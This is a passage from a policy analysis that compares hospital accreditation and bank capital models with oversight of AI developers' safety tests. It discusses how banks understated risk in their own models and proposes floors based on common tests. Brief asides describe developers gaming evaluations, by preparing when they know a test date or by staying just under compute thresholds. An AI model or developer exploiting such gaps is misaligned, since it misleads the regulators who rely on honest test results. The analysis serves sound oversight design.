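The disparity rate measures whether accreditors enforce the federal minimum, not whether accredited hospitals are safer for patients. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) examined the second question in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, using Medicare records from 2014 to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected. The records covered more than 4 million patients aged 65 and over admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six types of surgery. The researchers adjusted the results for differences in patients' risk.

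| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the study's preset threshold for statistical significance. The study also found no significant difference in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those accredited by other organizations. Patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher.

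News reports overstated this slightly when they said that accreditation makes no difference. If the gap in medical deaths is real and accreditation caused it, accreditation would save 40 lives for every 10,000 patients. But hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, pointed out that large, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation and that people expect them to have better results. He said the small effect "really makes you worry", according to Advisory Board (2018).

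Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, replied that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. He also cited a count of 170 statistical studies of accreditation or certification, of which 135 were favourable and 4 were negative. The first point is fair, since a rule on fire doors will rarely affect deaths from pneumonia. The count is less persuasive because it gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and journals may be more likely to publish favourable results.

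Lam and colleagues' results cast doubt on how much patients gain from private standards beyond the federal conditions. They don't show whether the federal minimum itself protects patients, because every hospital in the study had to meet it.

### The Joint Commission cuts its requirements

The Joint Commission had built up hundreds of requirements that hospitals did not need to meet for Medicare. It announced a cut of 400 requirements in 2023, and in June 2025 it announced that it would remove 714 from its hospital programme, according to the National Quality Forum's *Joint Commission Launches a Transformative Approach to Healthcare Accreditation*. The 2025 cut removed about half of the total. Since the shorter manual still has to cover every federal condition, the removed requirements must have duplicated others or exceeded the federal minimum.

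Jonathan Perlin, the Joint Commission's president, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission cuts standards by 50 in sweeping overhaul* that the changes were meant to improve care and reduce work for hospitals. He also hoped some certificates would eventually depend on measured results instead of site visits. In Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*, he described the discarded requirements as "standards whose time has passed".

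Both reasons are plausible, and Lam and colleagues' results suggest that many of the extra requirements did little for patients. But an accreditor competing for clients would also want to reduce those clients' workload, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered more. The cuts extended to building and fire safety, where accreditors had missed the most problems. ASHE's *Joint Commission Standards Receive Significant Updates* reports that the chapters on these subjects had contained 396 detailed requirements, and that the number for hospitals fell by 48%. With a shorter list, surveyors may check the sprinklers more thoroughly, or they may just finish sooner. Repeat surveys before and after the change could have shown which happened, but CMS had stopped doing them.

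The new manual separates the federal conditions from the Joint Commission's own National Performance Goals, and anyone can now search the standards online, so readers can see what a certificate adds to the federal minimum. The Joint Commission has also kept raising some standards. In January 2026 it made nurse staffing one of its goals and set expectations beyond Medicare's, according to McDermott's *Joint Commission announces key accreditation updates for 2026*.

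### New rules for accreditors

CMS proposed tighter control of accreditors in February 2024 and issued the final version, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), in June 2026, to take effect in June 2027. The 2024 proposal would have required accreditors to include the wording of the federal conditions in their standards but let them add stricter ones. This would make the federal minimum easier to recognise in every accreditor's manual.

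Accreditors were checking the same conditions in different ways, so shared wording would not be enough. CMS officials observing surveys saw one team review personnel files for only a practical nurse and a technician who drew blood, and none for registered nurses or pharmacists. Another accreditor allowed two days to survey any small rural hospital, regardless of how many outpatient sites it had. AAMC's *CMS Issues Final Rule on Accrediting Organization Oversight* explains that the rule standardises survey methods and staff training to match those of the state agencies.

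The rule also bans advance notice of surveys. Some accreditors had given hospitals up to an hour's warning or let them name dates to avoid, and some facilities told CMS they knew which week to expect a visit. Hospitals argued that they needed notice to check surveyors' identities and bring in the right staff. CMS replied that a hospital could use the time to add nurses or clear its corridors. AI evaluators face a similar problem if a developer knows which model they will test and when.

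Dinsmore's *Watching the Watchmen* reports that accreditors that perform badly will have to publish plans for improvement. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* reports that CMS was also concerned that some facilities had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them. A patient who looked only for the accreditor's seal would not have known about the expulsion.

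### Who pays the accreditor

Hospitals choose their accreditor and pay its fees, and four of the nine accreditors under the new rule also sell them advice. An accreditor might overlook faults at a hospital it has advised, to make the advice look effective, or exaggerate faults to sell more advice. The National Center for Health Research, which studies health policy on behalf of patients, told CMS that combining the two businesses undermines accreditation.

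In 2024 CMS proposed to bar accreditors from selling advice to a facility before its first survey, in the year before a renewal, or in response to a complaint. Accreditors replied that they understood the federal conditions best and kept their consultants separate from their surveyors. CMS decided that this separation was not enough, but the final rule restricts a narrower set of services than proposed and does not change who pays for the survey.

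No direct evidence shows that fees cause accreditors to miss faults. A surveyor who has no wish to please the client may still overlook a broken smoke barrier for lack of time or engineering knowledge. But fees can contribute indirectly, because an accreditor that sends fewer people for fewer days can charge less, and its surveys will then miss more even if every surveyor is honest. Minimum rules on team size and visit length might prevent this, but separating consultants from surveyors would not.

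Hospitals' choices suggest that organizations do not always seek the easiest certifier, although banks did with credit ratings. Before the 2025 cut, most hospitals used the Joint Commission, even though it required more than Medicare's minimum, which was all a state survey would have covered. Its reputation may have been worth the extra work. Speed also matters, since state agencies give low priority to first inspections of facilities that could use an accreditor instead.

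The federal minimum also limits what a hospital can gain by shopping for a lenient accreditor, because CMS can check every accreditor's findings against the same conditions. The accreditor cannot defend its findings by saying it applied a different standard, as a California IVO could.

Frontier AI has too few developers for regulators to copy the hospital system's sampling. CMS does not report a disparity rate based on fewer than five repeat surveys, and an AI certifier might have only three clients. A regulator would do better to retest every certified model and publish each disagreement with the certifier's results. It would also have to retest before release, because nobody can recall model weights once they are public. Hospital surveys are less urgent, since a state surveyor who arrives 60 days late can still get a hospital to repair its sprinklers.

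## Bank capital rules: banks' own risk models and a common floor

Bank regulation offers the best measurements of what happens when firms help define the standard they must meet. Since 2007, an international agreement, Basel II, has let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. These estimates determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. Researchers can later compare the estimates with actual defaults.

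### Capital and risk weights

A bank funds its lending partly with debt, such as customers' deposits, and partly with capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and profits the bank has kept. If borrowers don't repay, capital absorbs the losses first. Banks tend to hold less capital than would be best for the public, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue shift some of the cost of failure to others.

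The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees international minimum rules that each country has to adopt. Its *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains that a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. The bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by that total. With a minimum ratio of 8%, a €100 loan with a risk weight of 100% requires €8 of capital, and one with a weight of 50% requires €4.

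Basel II gave banks two ways to determine the risk weights. They could use a standard table, which assigned a 100% weight to loans to companies without an outside credit rating, or they could estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year and put that figure into a common formula. Banks needed their supervisor's approval to use their own models.

Unlike Developer B, which can set itself a lax limit on safeguard failures, a bank cannot lower the 8% minimum. A bank with an approved model does control how it measures its risk, like a developer that has to meet a common limit but can run its own tests.

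### Two banks with the same loans

Suppose Bank E and Bank F each have €80 million in capital and have lent €1 billion to the same companies on the same terms. Bank E's model estimates the average chance of default at 0.38% a year, and Bank F's estimates it at 0.54%.

| | Bank E | Bank F |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated default rate | 0.38% | 0.54% |
| Risk weight from the formula | 65% | 76% |
| Risk-weighted assets | €650 million | €760 million |
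| Capital ratio using its own model | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| Capital ratio using the standard table | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Bank E looks safer, although the two banks would lose the same amount in a recession. It can also grow faster, because it could lend another €538 million to similar companies before reaching the 8% minimum, while Bank F could lend only €316 million.

Their supervisor would struggle to tell which model was right. If the €1 billion consists of 1,000 equal loans, Bank E expects about four defaults a year and Bank F about five. Five defaults in a year would be unsurprising under either estimate.

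### The 2013 test

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) tested how much banks disagreed about the same borrowers. It asked 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions for estimates on a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers it had dealings with, so the figures were the ones it used to calculate its capital.

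The Committee then assumed that every bank had reported a capital ratio of 10%, and recalculated the ratios using the median risk weight for each borrower. One bank's ratio fell to 7.8% and another's rose to 11.8%. The average change was 0.8 percentage points, and 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of 10%.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were, and especially about how much a bank would lose in a default. For many government borrowers, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates was 25 to 35 percentage points wide. If one bank expects to lose 20% of a loan in a default and another expects to lose 50%, the second needs two and a half times as much capital for the loan.

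Large, highly rated borrowers seldom default, so banks had little data on such defaults and filled the gaps with judgement. Some applied one loss figure to nearly all their borrowers of a given type. National rules added to the differences between banks' estimates, as some supervisors counted certain borrowers as in default after 90 days without payment, while others allowed up to 180.

In a separate analysis of more than 100 banks' actual portfolios, the Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights for loans and similar assets to real differences in what the banks held, and the rest to the practices of banks and their supervisors. Most of the variation was therefore the kind the rules were meant to produce, but an investor comparing two banks' capital ratios could not tell how much of the gap came from differences in what they held.

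The test measured how much the banks disagreed, but couldn't show which of them were wrong. The bank whose ratio fell to 7.8% may have been right about its borrowers, and the median bank may have been too optimistic. The test also covered only part of each bank's business, and the Committee had to assume that the borrowers on its list were typical of the rest of their category.

### Understated defaults in Germany

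*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared banks' estimates with actual defaults, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 had chosen to use their own models.

Those 45 banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, because supervisors had to approve each model. For several years, a bank's estimated default rates determined its capital for some loans but not for others. The researchers could therefore find companies that had borrowed from two banks, only one of which gained from a low estimate. Both banks were estimating the same company's chance of default in the coming year.

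For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than estimates that did not. Bank E's estimate is about 29% lower than Bank F's.

The models also performed badly against actual defaults. The researchers divided the loans on the model-based system into four equal groups by their reported default rates. The last two columns show the capital needed for each €100 of unsecured lending.

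| Reported default rate | Actual rate as a multiple of reported rate | Capital based on reported rate | Capital based on actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Banks made the largest errors on the loans that looked safest. They reported an average estimated default rate of 0.06% for these loans, but 0.53% defaulted. Banks have the most to gain from underestimating risk on such loans, because under the capital formula a small cut to a very low estimate reduces required capital more than the same cut to a high one. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, an increase of 76% over what they had to hold against these unsecured loans.

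### Gaming or honest error?

The financial crisis does not explain the gap. The period included both a downturn and a recovery, and the same banks' estimates for loans still on the standard table were accurate in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards. Weak models don't explain it either, since banks moved their best ones to the new system first. These models predicted more accurately which companies would default, but their estimated default rates were too low.

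Two findings suggest that banks responded to the incentive. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower default rates for the same company than better-capitalised banks. Banks also charged higher interest on loans whose risk they understated (8.8% on average) than on loans on the standard table (7.9%), which suggests they knew the understated loans were riskier. The interest figures come from a small part of the sample, and the researchers had to infer them from repayment records and company accounts.

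Behn and colleagues accept that some of the bias may have been unintentional, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the business. That bank will then accumulate loans to companies whose risk it has underestimated, even if nobody there meant to mislead the supervisor.

Whatever caused the bias, supervisors had approved these models. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and check it against results every year. But supervisors examined models one at a time, often with too few defaults to prove a bias, and they did not see the interest rates. It would have been easy to notice if banks had lowered their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system, but they did not do so. The bias was greater in loans issued after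 the reform. The researchers found the bias by pooling data from all 45 banks.

An AI certifier that reviews one developer's tests has the same limited view as a bank supervisor reviewing one model. A regulator that collected every developer's results, along with records of later misuse, would have a better chance of noticing if tests across the industry understated the risk.

### The 72.5% floor

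In 2013 the Basel Committee considered mild remedies, such as more disclosure and published benchmarks for banks' risk estimates. It worried that banks would assume regulators considered a benchmark safe, and that cautious banks might lower their estimates to match it.

By 2017 the Committee had decided to restrict the models. It stopped banks from using their own estimates of losses on loans to large companies and other banks, where defaults are rare, and set minimum values for many other estimates. It also agreed an output floor, under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what the standard tables would produce. Like Medicare's minimum conditions for hospitals, the floor limits how far private standards can weaken the public one.

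If the loans in the example were Bank E's only assets, the floor would raise its risk-weighted assets from €650 million to €725 million and lower its capital ratio from 12.3% to 11.0%. Bank F's total of €760 million is already above the floor, so its ratio would stay at 10.5%. The gap between the two banks' ratios would shrink from 1.8 percentage points to 0.5.

The floor does not show which bank estimated its risk correctly. It also gives Bank F a small incentive to make its risk estimates more optimistic, because F could still cut its risk-weighted assets by €35 million before reaching the floor. Bank E would no longer benefit from more optimistic estimates.

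The level of the floor was a compromise. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* reports that disagreement over it delayed the whole agreement by a year. The Committee's projections, based on end-2021 data, showed the floor constraining almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6%, according to *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*. The overall increase in capital requirements looks modest. *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%* puts the combined effect of the final reforms on 84 large international banks at 2.1%.

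### Adoption in the EU, UK and US

The Committee originally wanted countries to introduce the floor at 50% in 2022 and reach 72.5% in 2027. They are running several years late.

The EU floor started at 50% in January 2025, is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some loans after that. Bank E's model produces 65% of the standard total, so the EU floor would not affect the bank until the floor rises to 70% in 2029. The UK plans to start at 60% in January 2027 and also reach 72.5% in 2030.

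The United States already has a stricter rule for its largest banks. They calculate their ratios with both the standard table and their own models, and the more demanding result applies (Holland & Knight, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*, 2026). This works like a floor of 100%. With a 100% weight in the standard table, Banks E and F would both have to use a ratio of 8.0%.

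In March 2026, US regulators proposed replacing the two calculations with a single one that uses standardised methods. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) reports that the regulators wanted to avoid the perceived uncertainty and volatility of model-based methods for trading and operational risks. The rules were not final at the start of December. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's Reuters report *Bowman* (2026).

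Replacing banks' models with common rules does not necessarily make capital requirements stricter, because governments can loosen a common standard for every firm at once. According to Mondaq's *Loosening The Reins* (2026), the single calculation would by itself raise requirements by an average of 1.4% for some banks. But Holland & Knight estimate that the whole package of changes would cut the largest banks' requirements by up to 4.8%.

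### The case against common weights

Regulators let banks use models because the earlier common standard had worked badly. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad categories, each with a fixed weight. Within a category, a riskier loan earned more interest but needed no more capital.

Suppose a bank can lend €100 to a stable company and earn €1 a year after costs and expected losses, or lend it to a riskier company and earn €2. If both loans need €8 of capital, the stable loan returns 12.5% on that capital and the riskier one 25%, so the flat weight pushes the bank towards the riskier company. If an accurate model raised the capital required for the riskier loan to €16, both loans would return 12.5% and the bank would have no reason to prefer the riskier one.

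The output floor brings back part of this problem. Once the floor applies to Bank E, the bank can replace safe borrowers with riskier ones until its own model's figure also reaches €725 million. Its borrowers' estimated default rate could rise from 0.38% to almost 0.49% before the bank needed any more capital.

AI laws that classify models by computing power have a similar weakness. Two models trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations both escape the main duties under the US state laws, even if better algorithms have made one of them much more dangerous. A developer has a reason to make its model as capable as it can while keeping the training run just below the threshold.

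Common weights can also lead every bank into the same mistake. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low risk weights made mortgage-backed securities attractive to banks, which helped make those securities a danger to the whole financial system. The Basel Committee wanted to preserve some diversity in how banks manage risk, because instability can follow if they all move in the same direction.

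Separate models protect against this to the extent that their errors are independent. If ten banks' models each had an independent 1-in-10 chance of omitting a danger, the chance that all ten would omit it would be 1 in 10 billion, compared with 1 in 10 if all the banks used one table with the same chance of error. But the German banks' errors were far from independent. Their models tended to understate risk because the banks faced the same incentive to hold less capital. Developers that write their own AI tests may also share blind spots if they all want to release their models quickly.

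### A floor for developers' own tests

AI regulators could combine a common test with developers' own tests, as the output floor combines tables with models. Suppose developer B's testers find 8 safeguard failures in 1,000 attempts, but a common test finds 40. Under a 72.5% floor, B's official figure could not be lower than 29, so B would fail a limit of 10. If developer A's more skilled testers find 3 failures and the common test finds only 2, A's official figure would remain 3. The regulator would still benefit from A's better test, even if a flaw in the common test caused it to miss failures.

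The 27.5% discount is harder to justify for AI than for banks. It rewards banks for investing in more accurate models, but it would let an AI developer with 13 failures on the common test report 9.4 and pass. A regulator could instead follow the current US approach and always use the worse of the common test result and the developer's own result.

Either version requires a common test that produces a meaningful number. Bank regulators could write a standard table because ordinary companies default often enough to provide evidence, and they restricted banks' use of their own models for borrowers that rarely default. AI regulators could calculate a floor for safeguard failures or simulated cyberattacks, but not yet for biological weapons risk, because there is no suitable common test for it.
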